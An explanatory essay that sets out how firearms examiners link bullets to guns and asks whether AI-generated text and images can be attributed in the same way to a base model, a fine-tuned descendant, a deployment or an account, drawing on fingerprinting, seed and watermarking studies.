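# Class and Individual Characteristics in Forensic Matching: Can AI-Generated Text and Images Be Attributed to a Specific Model?

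## How examiners link a bullet to a gun

Forensic firearms examiners compare fired bullets and cartridge cases, usually under a microscope, to find out which gun fired them. They separate the marks that every gun of a type leaves from the marks they consider unique to one gun, then report an identification, an elimination or no conclusion. Can investigators trace AI-generated text and images to a specific model by sorting their features in the same way, and could they use a measured procedure where firearms examiners use judgement?

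A toolmark is the mark a hard object leaves when it presses or slides against a softer one. Examiners treat a gun barrel as a tool and the bullet as the object it marks. *The Foundations of Firearm and Toolmark Identification* (2013), a statement by SWGGUN, a working group of examiners, dates the first published observation of toolmarks to 1905.

### How a barrel marks a bullet

Manufacturers cut or press spiral grooves, called rifling, into the inner wall of a barrel. The raised strips between the grooves are called lands. Rifling makes the bullet spin, which keeps its flight straight. The bullet fits the bore tightly and is softer than the steel, so it takes an impression of the wall as it leaves. Firearm Examiner Training's *General Rifling Characteristics*, a lesson in an online course, explains that each land leaves a lower strip along the side of the bullet and each groove leaves a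 higher one.

The manufacturer chooses the number of grooves, their width and the direction in which they twist. These are class characteristics, meaning features fixed by design and shared by every item of the type. *General Rifling Characteristics*, training material from the US National Institute of Justice, lists four for a bullet: calibre (the diameter of the bore), the number of land and groove impressions, the dimensions of those impressions, and the direction of twist. Together they can point an investigator towards certain brands and models, but they cannot identify an individual gun.

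To link a bullet to a particular gun, examiners rely on accidental, microscopic damage inside the barrel. As a tool cuts the barrel, its edge wears, and chips of metal form there and break away, so the edge keeps changing. It leaves microscopic ridges and rough spots in the bore, and use, corrosion and abuse add more over the years. These irregularities scratch fine parallel lines, called striae, into a bullet as it slides past. Marks with this random origin are called individual characteristics, and examiners assume that no other barrel will reproduce the same pattern.

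Examiners have the most trouble with subclass characteristics, which fall between class and individual characteristics. Suppose the cutting tool has a nick in its edge that lasts for thirty barrels before it wears away. All thirty barrels may then carry the same fine line. The line is not a class characteristic, because nobody designed it, and it is not individual either, because thirty guns share it. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US body that drafts forensic standards, describes subclass marks as ones that repeat virtually unchanged over a limited run of items made one after another. Under the microscope they can look just like individual marks. OSAC's *Standard Scale of Source Conclusions and Criteria for Toolmark Examinations*, a proposed standard, therefore calls for examiners to check every mark they rely on for subclass influence, and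 to inspect the working surface of the tool if they have it. Examiners must not use agreement that could come from subclass marks to support an identification.

### Test fires and the comparison microscope

Examiners compare the bullet from the crime scene, called the questioned bullet, with bullets fired from the suspect gun. They cannot easily compare it with the inside of the barrel, because the barrel's wall is hard to see and the bullet's surface is roughly its negative. The laboratory fires the gun into a water tank, which stops the bullet without damaging it. The recovered bullet is called a test fire or a known. Laboratories normally make more than one test fire to learn how consistently the gun repeats its marks. Some guns repeat them poorly, and an examiner could not tell this from a single test fire.

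The comparison microscope has two stages, one for each bullet, and uses lenses, prisms and mirrors to show both images in a single view, divided by a fine line. According to Firearms Analyst Training, another online course, before laboratories adopted it, examiners looked at one item after the other through an ordinary microscope and then compared photographs side by side. The split view lets an examiner see whether the striae on one bullet continue across the line into the striae on the other. Typical magnifications are between 10 and 50 times.

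### A comparison from start to finish

Examiners work in a fixed order, looking at general features first and then at fine ones. *Is a Match Really a Match?*, the FBI's primer on its own procedure, calls these steps level one and level two.

In a hypothetical case, police recover a 9mm bullet from a wall and seize two 9mm pistols. The examiner first checks calibre, but the bullet's diameter fits both guns, so neither can be ruled out. The examiner then counts the marks left by the barrel's rifling. The bullet has six land impressions and six groove impressions, which lean to the right, while bullets test-fired from the first pistol have only four of each. A barrel with four grooves cannot leave six groove impressions, so the examiner eliminates the first pistol without any microscopic work.

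The second pistol has six grooves with a right twist. The examiner next measures the widths of the land and groove impressions. Firearm Examiner Training teaches examiners to record each width to the nearest thousandth of an inch, with a dash for any impression too damaged to measure. If the land impressions on the questioned bullet are about 0.075 inch wide and the groove impressions about 0.111 inch, and the test-fired bullets have the same widths within the range that the gun itself produces, every class characteristic agrees. The pistol then belongs to a group, perhaps a very large one, of guns that could have fired the bullet.

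The striae matter only from this point on. The examiner places the questioned bullet on one stage and a test fire on the other, and turns one of them until a distinctive run of lines in one land impression continues across the dividing line. A short run can agree by chance, so the examiner then turns both bullets together, one land impression at a time, to check whether the lines keep agreeing around the circumference. Agreement tends to persist if the bullets came from the same barrel, whereas chance agreement between bullets from different barrels tends to end at the next land. Even bullets from the same barrel don't agree everywhere, because no two shots mark a bullet identically and impact may have damaged the crime-scene bullet.

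Examiners can reliably settle many comparisons at level one. In the Bullet Black Box Study, the research organisation Noblis and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 49 practising examiners compare bullets whose origin the organisers knew. According to the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), when the bullets differed in calibre, examiners reached an exclusion (or elimination) in all but three comparisons. Those three all involved damaged bullets and were judged inconclusive. Every wrong identification in the study involved two bullets that class characteristics could not separate, because they had the same calibre and the same number and width of lands and grooves.

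### How much agreement is enough

The rule for level two comes from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the profession's main body. Under AFTE's theory of identification, an examiner may give an opinion of common origin when two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient when the individual characteristics agree more closely than in the best agreement known between marks from different tools, and when that agreement is consistent with the agreement known between marks from the same tool. Under the theory, when both conditions hold, the chance that another tool made the mark is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility".

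An identification requires both conditions. Suppose two bullets agree better than any two bullets from different guns ever have, but much less well than test fires from the gun in question agree with one another. The pair meets the first condition but not the second, so the examiner should not make an identification.

An earlier wording of the theory referred only to "agreement". In February 2011 an AFTE committee added the words "individual characteristics" in two places to account for subclass marks. The change closes a gap, because under the older wording two bullets from neighbouring barrels could have met the test if they shared a strong set of subclass lines.

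The theory lists what the examiner should compare, which is the relative height or depth, width, curvature and spacing of the peaks, ridges and furrows, but it gives no number of lines that must agree and no score that a pair must reach. Researchers have proposed counts, and computer programs can score surfaces, but in 2013 SWGGUN noted that examiners did not routinely use such methods in casework. In the third clause of the theory, AFTE acknowledges that the interpretation is "subjective in nature", founded on scientific principles and on the examiner's training and experience.

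The subjectivity enters through the phrase "best agreement" between different tools. NIJ's *AFTE Theory of Identification*, a training page, defines the standard as the best non-match known to each individual examiner, ideally from exercises during the first period of training. AFTE's *Best Known Non-matching Agreement in Toolmarks*, a glossary entry, also includes agreement that others in the profession have observed in rigorous studies. Either way, the examiner compares the view through the microscope with something they remember or have seen in a photograph.

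Under this rule, the threshold for an identification depends on the examiner's experience. An examiner who has studied two thousand pairs of bullets from different guns has probably seen a closer accidental match than one who has studied two hundred, and so should require more agreement before making an identification. Two competent examiners can therefore apply the same rule to the same bullets and reach different conclusions. Something like this seems to happen in practice. The Bullet Black Box Working Group reports that when participants in the Bullet Black Box Study disagreed about the same bullets, one had nearly always reached a conclusion while the other had found too little evidence to do so. In less than 1% of the cases, one examiner made an identification and the other an exclusion.

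The FBI primer concedes that the criteria are "subjective in practice" but argues that this does not make them unreliable. It compares examiners to dentists, who learn to recognise decay on X-rays by looking at many films of healthy and decayed teeth. The analogy is reasonable, since people can be very good at distinctions they cannot explain. But if nobody can inspect the threshold, the only way to know whether it is right is to test examiners on bullets whose origin the testers know but the examiners don't.

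### The scale of conclusions

Examiners report the outcome on a scale that AFTE members adopted in April 1992. It has three conclusions, and the middle one has three subdivisions, which examiners call A, B and C. OSAC's proposed standard keeps the same steps but gives each subdivision its own name, making a five-level scale.

| Conclusion | What the examiner finds | Name on the OSAC scale |
|---|---|---|
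| Identification | All discernible class characteristics agree, and individual characteristics agree more closely than marks from different tools can | Identification |
| Inconclusive A | Class characteristics agree; individual characteristics agree in part, but too little for an identification | Insufficient Support for Identification |
| Inconclusive B | Class characteristics agree; individual marks are absent, too few or too inconsistent to count either way | Insufficient Support for Either Exclusion or Identification |
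| Inconclusive C | Class characteristics agree; individual characteristics disagree, but too little for an elimination | Insufficient Support for Exclusion |
| Elimination | Class characteristics, individual characteristics or both disagree significantly | Exclusion |

On OSAC's scale, "Insufficient Support for Exclusion" means that the examiner leans towards concluding that the bullets came from different guns but cannot say so firmly. The Bullet Black Box Study shortens this to the clearer LeanExcl, and its opposite to LeanID. Examiners can also call a bullet "unsuitable", a verdict outside the scale, when it is too damaged or has too few marks for any comparison.

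Many laboratories drop the subdivisions and report a plain "inconclusive". Of the participants in the Bullet Black Box Study, 63% used the three-level scale in their own casework and 37% used the five-level scale. The participants were volunteers, so these shares may not hold for the whole profession, but they show that the shorter scale is common. Someone who reads only "inconclusive" cannot tell whether the examiner nearly made an identification, nearly made an elimination or had no useful marks to compare.

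The FBI primer describes another way in which both scales lose information. Every inconclusive result in the table requires the class characteristics to agree. That agreement is itself evidence that the gun fired the bullet, since only a small fraction of the guns in the area will be of a make and model that leaves such marks, but "inconclusive" sounds neutral. The primer explains that examiners cannot put a figure on the class evidence because the numbers of guns made and owned keep changing and are hard to obtain. It acknowledges that reports will sometimes favour the defendant as a result.

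### Why some laboratories forbid one kind of elimination

The scale lets examiners report an elimination when individual characteristics disagree, even if all class characteristics agree. Many laboratories forbid this, so their examiners may report only an identification or an inconclusive result for two bullets of the same class. The restriction seems odd at first, because if matching striae show that one gun fired both bullets, it seems that non-matching striae should show that two guns did.

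The same gun can leave different striae over time because wear slowly alters its barrel. According to the FBI primer, the first bullet through a barrel will usually still correspond well to the hundredth, or even to the five-hundredth or thousandth, but may not correspond to the fifty-thousandth. Rust, rough cleaning or deliberate tampering can alter the barrel much faster. If the striae on a crime-scene bullet don't match those on a test fire from a gun that police found two years later, the bullet may have come from a different gun, or the barrel may have changed in the meantime. Use cannot explain a mismatch in the number of grooves, because it does not add or remove them.

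To eliminate on striae alone, the examiner therefore has to know what happened to the gun in between. Firearm Examiner Training's *Elimination* asks for detailed and documented knowledge of the weapon's history, and adds that many experienced examiners have never made an elimination of this kind. SWGGUN's *Elimination Factors Related to FA/TM Examinations* calls it an exceptional situation and names six things to weigh:

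- the condition of the tool's working surface and of the material it marked
- what the working surface is made of
- the time between the event and the analysis
- the history of the tool
- the number of items
- how consistently the individual characteristics reproduce

The number of items being compared affects what an examiner can conclude. OSAC gives the example of four questioned bullets that plainly came from one unknown gun, because they share a clear and stable set of individual marks, and a fifth bullet of the same class that has almost none of those marks. Because the four bullets show that the gun leaves consistent marks, an examiner can justify excluding it as the source of the fifth, provided that no long gap in time or change of ammunition could explain the difference.

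Different types of bullet can take different marks from the same barrel, which can lead examiners to wrongly conclude that they came from different guns. Almost all the wrong exclusions in the Bullet Black Box Study came from pairs in which one gun had fired both a full metal jacket bullet and a hollow point. Examiners seem to know that exclusions can be unreliable, since 18 of the 49 participants never excluded a pair from the same make and model of gun, although their laboratories allowed it.

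### Consecutively made barrels

All of this assumes that barrels differ in their fine marks. A severe test of that assumption compares barrels made one after another on the same machine. They have the same design, and nearly the same cutting edge shaped them, because the tool had almost no time to wear between one and the next. These barrels should be the most likely to produce bullets that an examiner cannot tell apart, and any subclass marks will also be at their strongest. Barrels from different factories make a poor test because they differ for many other reasons. SWGGUN describes studies of consecutively made barrels as the field's testing model for more than fifty years.

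The largest study began with David Brundage in the 1990s and is still running. *An Update on a World Wide Study of Bullets* (Hamby, Warren and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The organisers took ten consecutively rifled 9mm barrels, made by Ruger for its P-85 pistol, and fired 1,680 cartridges through each, using the same pistol and slide throughout. They sorted the bullets into 240 test sets. Each set held two known bullets from every barrel, labelled as such, and fifteen unknown bullets from the same ten barrels, with one to three from each. The organisers grouped the bullets by firing order, so that the known and unknown bullets from each barrel in a set were fired when the barrel was in the same state of wear.

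By 2024, 792 people in 36 countries had taken the test, including the 67 in Brundage's original study. None assigned a bullet to the wrong barrel. Five participants reported inconclusive results for a total of eight bullets out of nearly 12,000.

That is strong evidence that neighbouring barrels of this make leave different marks and that trained people can see the difference. It is much weaker evidence about casework, because the right barrel was always in the envelope. A participant who found that an unknown bullet looked more like those from barrel 4 than those from the other nine could write down "4" and be correct, without deciding whether the agreement was good enough for an identification. AFTE's theory depends on that judgement, and the test hardly required it. The bullets were also in good condition, having been recovered from a water tank, and the organisers had examined a tenth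 of the sets beforehand to check that the marks were sufficient.

The Bullet Black Box Study removed that help. Each set was a separate comparison, of either one questioned bullet with three knowns or two questioned bullets, and the bullets compared might have come from different guns. When they came from different guns of the same make, model and calibre, examiners gave relatively few exclusions and a great many inconclusive results. Damaged bullets, varied ammunition and laboratory rules on exclusion also contributed, so the change of design does not fully explain the contrast with the near-perfect sorting among ten known barrels. Still, both results concern the same skill, and courts more often need results on single pairs. An official assessment of the evidence is overdue. As of late November 2026, NIST had not published the draft of *Firearm Examination*, its review of the field's scientific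 foundations.

According to the FBI primer, every physical object is unique at some level, so the useful question is whether a trained person or a machine can reliably tell marks made by one tool from marks made by others. This reasoning applies well beyond guns.

### Fingerprints, closed sets and open sets

Put to AI models, that question concerns what researchers call fingerprints. A model, here, is one trained set of weights that produces text or images. Its fingerprint is a statistical pattern in what it produces that helps to tell it from other models and that nobody put there on purpose. An image generator may leave a faint regularity across the pixels, too weak for the eye to notice. A language model may favour certain words or sentence openings a little more than its rivals do. (A pattern that a developer adds deliberately, for later detection, is a watermark.)

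A model's "fingerprint" is a statistical pattern in its output that may belong to that model alone or to a family of models with a common ancestor. In firearms terms, it could be a class, subclass or individual characteristic. The word can mislead because people take a human fingerprint to belong to one person.

Attribution, the attempt to name the source, takes the same two forms as the bullet tests. Closed-set attribution, like the ten-barrel test, assumes that the true source is on a list of candidate models. The program compares a text or image with each candidate and returns the closest. If the list has ten models and the sample came from an eleventh, the program will still return one of the ten. Open-set attribution allows for a source that is not on the list. The program then needs a threshold for how close the best candidate must be to count as a match, and someone has to choose that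 threshold.

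## Deciding what counts as the source of an AI output

Anyone listing the possible sources of an AI output must first decide what counts as a source. Firearms examiners rarely have this problem because only one gun fired a given bullet, but "Which AI wrote this?" can have several correct answers at once. If a chatbot wrote a forged letter that a newspaper received, the letter's source could mean the design of the network, the base model that a company trained from scratch, a modified version that someone else made from it, the release of a particular month, the website that ran the model, or the customer who typed the request.

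What counts as the source depends on who is asking. A developer who suspects a rival of copying its weights wants to identify the base model, regardless of who used it. The police probably want to identify the customer, and knowing the base model will hardly help them if a million people use it.

| Level of source | What it is | Firearms counterpart | Marks that could identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
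| Architecture | The design of the network | The design of a barrel, such as its calibre and number of grooves | Side effects of the design, often hard to read |
| Base model | One set of weights trained from scratch | The cutting tool that rifled a run of barrels | Patterns from its training data and from random variation in training |
| Descendant | A model made from a base model | One barrel from that run | Patterns that the later training added |
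| Dated version | One release under a name that stays the same | The same gun after a change of barrel | Differences between the old weights and the new |
| Deployment | One running installation of a model | None; it would take two guns whose barrels agree to the last scratch | Settings, hidden instructions, the operator's watermark key |
| User account | The customer who made the request | The registered owner of the gun | A watermark that encodes the account; the operator's logs |

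Product names are a poor guide to these levels. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) measured language models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter often lists one set of weights under several names, such as a dated release, a "latest" label and a free tier. Bruckner therefore distinguishes a checkpoint (one saved set of weights), an endpoint (one route by which customers reach it) and a family (checkpoints with common ancestry). One name can also cover several sets of weights. For *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) collected answers from the chatbot Grok, but some of the records lack a version number, so the label may cover two versions.

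Architecture seems to be the natural counterpart of calibre, but it is harder to identify from the output. Vonderfecht and Liu (2024), in *Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks*, trained 180 networks that enlarge small photographs, using five architectures, and then trained classifiers to infer a network's design from a photograph it had enlarged. When a new network differed from the known ones only in the random numbers used in training, the classifier identified its architecture correctly 74% of the time. On networks that other researchers had published, its accuracy was 23%, where guessing would give 20%. The classifiers identified the enlargement factor (double or quadruple) much more reliably, with 100% accuracy in the easier test.

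Two models with the same architecture can leave different fingerprints. The image generator Playground v2 uses the architecture of another generator, SDXL, but its developers trained it from scratch. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, found that Playground v2's fingerprint was as far from SDXL's as from those of two older generators. A match to SDXL's fingerprint therefore reflects something about SDXL's training or components, not just its architecture.

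### Generations of tool marks

The table compares a base model with a cutting tool because firearms examiners explain subclass marks by counting tool marks in generations. When a cutter shapes the tip of a tool in a factory, it leaves first-generation marks on the tip. When a burglar later forces a window with that tool, the tip leaves second-generation marks on the frame.

Whether a mark is an individual or a subclass characteristic depends on which source the examiner is trying to identify. Suppose a cutter shapes the tips of six tools before its edge changes, leaving the same ridges on each. The ridges are individual characteristics if the examiner wants to know which cutter shaped a tip, since no other cutter has that edge. But they are subclass characteristics if the question is which of the six tools forced a window, because any of the six could have left the same marks.

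Bullets carry second-generation marks, because a rifling tool marks the barrel and the barrel marks the bullet. Not all of these are subclass marks, since each barrel also has random imperfections of its own. A later stage of manufacture can also remove marks that several tools shared. For example, forging may leave shared marks on a batch of chisels, but the final grinding gives each tip a new surface.

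The same reasoning applies to a base model and its descendants. Suppose a company trains a language model that accidentally learns to start slightly too many sentences with "notably". Six other companies fine-tune the model for their own products, and all six keep the habit. The habit may be an individual characteristic for deciding whether the base model or one of its descendants wrote a letter, but it is a subclass characteristic for deciding which of the six products did. An investigator who relied on it to choose among the products could accuse the wrong company. Descendants often inherit such patterns if the later training was light, as Chen and colleagues found for image generators, while heavy retraining tends to remove them, much as final grinding removes inherited marks from a chisel.

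Unlike a rifling cutter, which never fires a bullet, a base model can produce output itself, so it remains a possible source alongside its descendants. A pattern unique to one fine-tuned model becomes a subclass characteristic if someone fine-tunes that model again and the pattern survives. Firearms examiners do not have to consider this change, because barrels do not produce other barrels. For a published model, investigators should ask whether the pattern was still unique to it on the date the text or image was made.

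In many image generators, the family marks and the individual marks come from different components. The backbone produces a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns it into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and restore them. Developers who make a new variant often change the backbone and keep the autoencoder. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses signs of the autoencoder to find the family and signs of the backbone to choose among its members. An investigator who looked only at the autoencoder's traces would have little chance of distinguishing two variants with the same autoencoder.

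A model's components can also be swapped. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with that of version 2.1, their method attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1. Firearms are a close parallel, since a bullet's striae come from the barrel and an owner can fit that barrel to another frame. The decoder doesn't always determine the attribution, though. Images from SDXL and two newer generators were still attributed to their original family after passing through another family's autoencoder.

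### Where individuality begins

A gun barrel's individuality begins with accidents of machining, and a model's begins with random variation in training. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a shuffled order, both controlled by a number called the seed. Two training runs with the same design and data but different seeds will usually produce models of about the same quality with different weights, which makes these models the closest AI equivalent of two consecutively made barrels.

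Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) ran this test on image generators in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, pairs a network that makes images with one that tries to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. The researchers trained ten copies of a GAN called ProGAN on the same photographs, changing only the seed. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 images to choose among the ten generators and real photographs, and tested it on another 10,000. It was right 99.14% of the time for faces and 97.04% for bedrooms, compared with about 9% for guessing. A simple comparison of raw pixels did hardly better than guessing, so the differences between the generators' images were not obvious.

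The researchers also varied the training data. The classifier could distinguish generators even when their training sets of 100,000 photographs differed by a single picture, because changing one picture alters one step of training, which affects every later step. As a check, the researchers trained two generators with the same seed and otherwise identical conditions. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, which shows that it had been detecting the effects of random variation and not some quirk of how the images were stored or labelled.

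Vonderfecht and Liu repeated the seed test on their photograph-enlarging networks. In each of thirty groups, three networks differed only in seed, and the classifier told them apart with 98.6% accuracy on average and 87.3% in the hardest group. They had expected the task to be harder, because an enlarged photograph has to stay close to the original, which leaves the network little freedom. Across all 180 networks, the classifier was about ten percentage points more accurate on those trained to produce plausible detail, which have more freedom, than on those trained to stay as close as possible to the correct pixels. Text is probably also easier to attribute when the model has more freedom. Any model should answer "what is 17 times 23?" with 391, so the number can't be used to identify the model that produced it.

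Like the test with ten Ruger barrels, both experiments were closed-set tests with plenty of reference images. They show that the marks exist, but they are much weaker evidence that a single image from an unknown generator can be attributed. Both also used older kinds of network. Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and there is less evidence that seeds make these models individual.

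In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model return nearly the same picture on every attempt. The prompts that did this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a different effect on version 2.1, and the researchers rarely mistook one source model for another. However, those models differed in more than their seeds, so the result doesn't show that models differing only in seed could be told apart. An investigator also has to run the model repeatedly to see the effect, so a single picture found online isn't enough to show it.

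*The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that two diffusion models trained separately on 500 images each could make highly similar pictures if they received the same sequence of random noise during generation. With different noise, the similarity disappeared. What a picture shows may therefore depend more on the noise in that run than on which of two similar models produced it, so a distinctive-looking picture is not necessarily the mark of a distinctive model. There could still be a faint difference in the pixels, since Yu and colleagues' generators also differed in ways that a plain comparison of pixels missed.

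### Language models trained on identical data

Text gives a weaker result. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained their own language models so that they could remove one difference between models at a time. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), then had it continue many web pages from the first 50 characters. One classifier used only how often each token appeared, and another, itself a language model, used the whole passage.

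For comparison, the second classifier reached 85.0% on six public models from different developers, where guessing gives 16.7%. It did much worse once the training data were identical. With three models in each test, guessing gives 33.3%:

| What differed between the three models | Token counts only | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
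| Seed, controlling both starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The seed therefore has a detectable but weak effect on the text. If the classifier's errors are split evenly between the two wrong models, it would pick the true source for about 46 of every hundred passages and each of the others for about 27. Taking its most frequent answer across a hundred independent passages from one source would usually identify the right model, but its answer for a single forged letter would be wrong more often than right.

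The mark also fades with further training. When Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, models trained on the same text that differed only in starting weights, or only in data order, became harder to tell apart. A gun barrel, by contrast, gains new individual marks as it is used. Commercial developers now train on many trillions of tokens, so text from two large models that differed only in seed might be very hard to tell apart.

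A model's size may also affect how much its random seed distinguishes it from other models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, but the smaller ones never did. Frequent words and grammatical words such as "of" converged more reliably than rare words and content words, so any trace of the seed that survives in a large model is more likely to be in its rarer vocabulary.

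The seed seems to leave a more durable trace inside the model. *Transformers Are Born Biased (2026)* reports fingerprints in the internal states of language models that differ from seed to seed and persist through training, even when the models are trained on the same data in the same order. An investigator who has the weights may thus be able to separate two models whose text looks the same, whereas firearms examiners have to rely on the bullets.

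Random seeds determine where individuality could begin, but attribution rarely has to depend on them alone, because two companies almost never train on the same data. In Suzuki and colleagues' comparison of public models, some of the most useful clues came from the data. The Japanese model Sarashina2, for instance, tended to produce "XXXX", a string that often replaces telephone numbers and e-mail addresses in cleaned text. Although this tendency is not a random accident, it may point to one model as long as no other developer trains on text cleaned in the same way. If another developer did, it would become a class or subclass characteristic.

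Firearms examiners explain individual characteristics by their random origin, such as accidents of machining. This explanation is too narrow for models, because a developer's deliberate choice can also leave a unique mark if no other developer made the same choice. An investigator has to check what other developers did before treating such a mark as unique, whereas accidents of machining give some reason to expect two guns to differ before anyone compares them.

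Fine-tuning adds individual characteristics. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same base model on the same examples in different orders, and the whole-passage classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time. This is only seven points above guessing, but it shows that even models with the same base and the same training examples are not quite the same source.

### Weights copy exactly and do not wear

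The comparison with gun barrels fails most seriously when the source to be identified is a particular deployment of a model. No factory can make two barrels with identical scratches, but anyone can copy a model's weights exactly. If a developer publishes its weights and a thousand people download them, even the best possible comparison between a text and that model will fit all thousand installations equally well.

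Using copies of a model does not make them differ, because generating text does not alter the weights. Investigators can therefore use a saved copy to produce fresh reference samples years later, without the doubts about wear that trouble firearms examiners. But they cannot tell two copies apart by wear, as they eventually could with two guns. Models on commercial services do change, but all at once, when the operator replaces the weights, and the old version may then be unavailable for comparison.

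Only something outside the weights can distinguish two deployments of the same model. One possibility is numerical precision. Operators often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization, and different chips and software also round their calculations differently. These differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Bruckner asked models short questions with the sampling randomness turned off. Within one provider, 90.4% of the questions got the same answer every time, but the share fell to 84.5% when Bruckner pooled answers from different providers. A mismatch of this kind may show that two installations work differently, but a match proves little because every operator who uses the same software and rounding will produce it.

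The operator's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, can have a far more visible effect. An operator can use it to give the model a name, keep its answers short or have it recommend the operator's products. If a forged letter contains an odd phrase from one company's prompt, the phrase is a useful lead but not proof, because prompts leak and anyone with a copy can run the same instructions on the same weights. Access to a search engine changes the output in a similar way. Żatuchin therefore treats Google's Gemini 3 Flash with search and without it as two sources, although the underlying model is the same.

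Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words, and the maximum length of an answer. They are easy to set and share, so they can at best separate groups of deployments. A classifier can also mistake their effects for traits of the model. In one part of Żatuchin's collection, 83.1% of Gemini's answers stopped in the middle of a sentence, compared with 2.2% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, probably because the collecting program limited their length. A classifier could have learned to recognise Gemini by its unfinished sentences, so Żatuchin cut every answer to its first 800 characters.

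A change in how answers are collected can also prevent a classifier from identifying a source it would otherwise identify. When Żatuchin tested a classifier on 120 Grok answers collected with web search turned on, it attributed none of them to Grok. The version of Grok may also have changed, so web search may not fully explain the result. Either way, reference samples should come from the deployment under investigation, with the same settings, or the comparison may reflect the settings instead of the model.

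None of these marks is tied to one operator. To identify an operator, investigators need something that other operators cannot simply copy, such as a secret watermark key, or evidence outside the text, such as a log. An operator's log can show which account requested a passage and when, and it is the only evidence discussed here that routinely leads to a customer. But a log is more like a gun shop's sales register than a mark on a bullet, because it depends on the operator having kept honest records and being willing to search them. It also identifies only an account, which someone else may have used, and a person who finds the passage online can republish it without using the account.

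### Watermarks, serial numbers and microstamps

A watermark is deliberate, and investigators also check it differently from a fingerprint. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes fingerprinting as a comparison of similarity and watermarking as verification with a key. An investigator using a fingerprint compares an output with known samples and must consider whether another source could have produced something similar. For a watermark, the investigator runs a detector that holds the key. The designer can calculate how often unmarked text would pass the detector by chance, so investigators don't have to assume that the mark is naturally unique.

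A gun's serial number is on the frame, not the bullet, so it helps only once the police have the gun. This makes it a poor analogy for a watermark, though people often compare the two. Its closest counterpart is a checksum, a short code computed from a model's weights file that shows whether a seized file is an exact copy. Developers can also train a model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase. This helps if investigators can query the suspect model, but ordinary output will not contain the reply. Liu and colleagues note that some researchers call this technique fingerprinting and others watermarking. It has more in common with a watermark because the developer plants the reply on purpose.

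A watermark in a text or an image is closer to a microstamp. In microstamping, the manufacturer engraves a tiny code on a part such as the firing pin, and the gun stamps that code into every cartridge case it fires. Like a watermark, the code is part of the evidence itself, and a person who finds it can interpret it without a theory of random scratches. A gun owner can defeat a microstamp by filing down or replacing the firing pin, and a user can defeat a text watermark by rewriting the text until the detector no longer responds. Even an intact mark shows only where the item came from, not how it got to the scene, because a criminal can scatter cartridge cases collected at a shooting range and a forger can paste a genuinely watermarked paragraph into a false document.

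The source a watermark identifies depends on where the developer puts the watermark. Stable Signature, one of several image designs that Wang and colleagues describe, adjusts the decoder so that every image it produces carries a signature. The mark is therefore part of the weights, and anyone who copies the weights copies the mark too. The mark can identify the model, but it can identify a deployment only if the developer gives each customer a decoder with a different signature. Someone who has the weights could replace the decoder with an unmarked one.

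Tree-Ring instead places a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. An operator can add the pattern while the service is running, so two companies with identical weights can use different patterns. A third company that downloads the same weights and leaves the pattern out will produce unmarked images. In principle, an operator could give every account its own key, and the mark would then reach the last row of the table. Even then, it would identify only the account that made the image, and someone else could have used that account with a stolen password, just as someone can fire a stolen gun.

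### Tracing a text and testing a service

Investigators may start with a text and want to identify its source, or they may start with a running service and want to know which model it uses. A found text is fixed, it may be short or edited, and the prompt is usually unknown. With a live service, an examiner can submit prompts of their own choice as often as necessary, much as a firearms examiner can test-fire a gun in the laboratory with chosen ammunition.

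Customers have a commercial reason to run the second kind of test, because a provider may advertise an expensive model and quietly serve a cheaper or more heavily rounded one. Bruckner's July 2026 study shows how little output this check needs. When language models are asked for a random number between 1 and 100, their answers are far from random. Out of 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53.

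Bruckner used ten such tasks, including naming a random animal, a favourite colour and the result of a coin toss, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations of task and language. Most models answered each combination 30 times, and the most expensive ones 15 times. The census covered 165 models and more than 326,000 answers, and cost $34.44.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each question and averaged the results. The divergence measures how much each model's distribution of answers differs from the mean of the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. For example, if one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 half the time, the divergence is about 0.31.

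Bruckner then tested claims of identity. In genuine trials, half of a model's answers served as the reference and the other half represented the service under test. In false trials, the two halves came from different models. At the cut-off where the rate of accepting false claims equalled the rate of rejecting true ones, both were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, this equal error rate rose to 10.6%.

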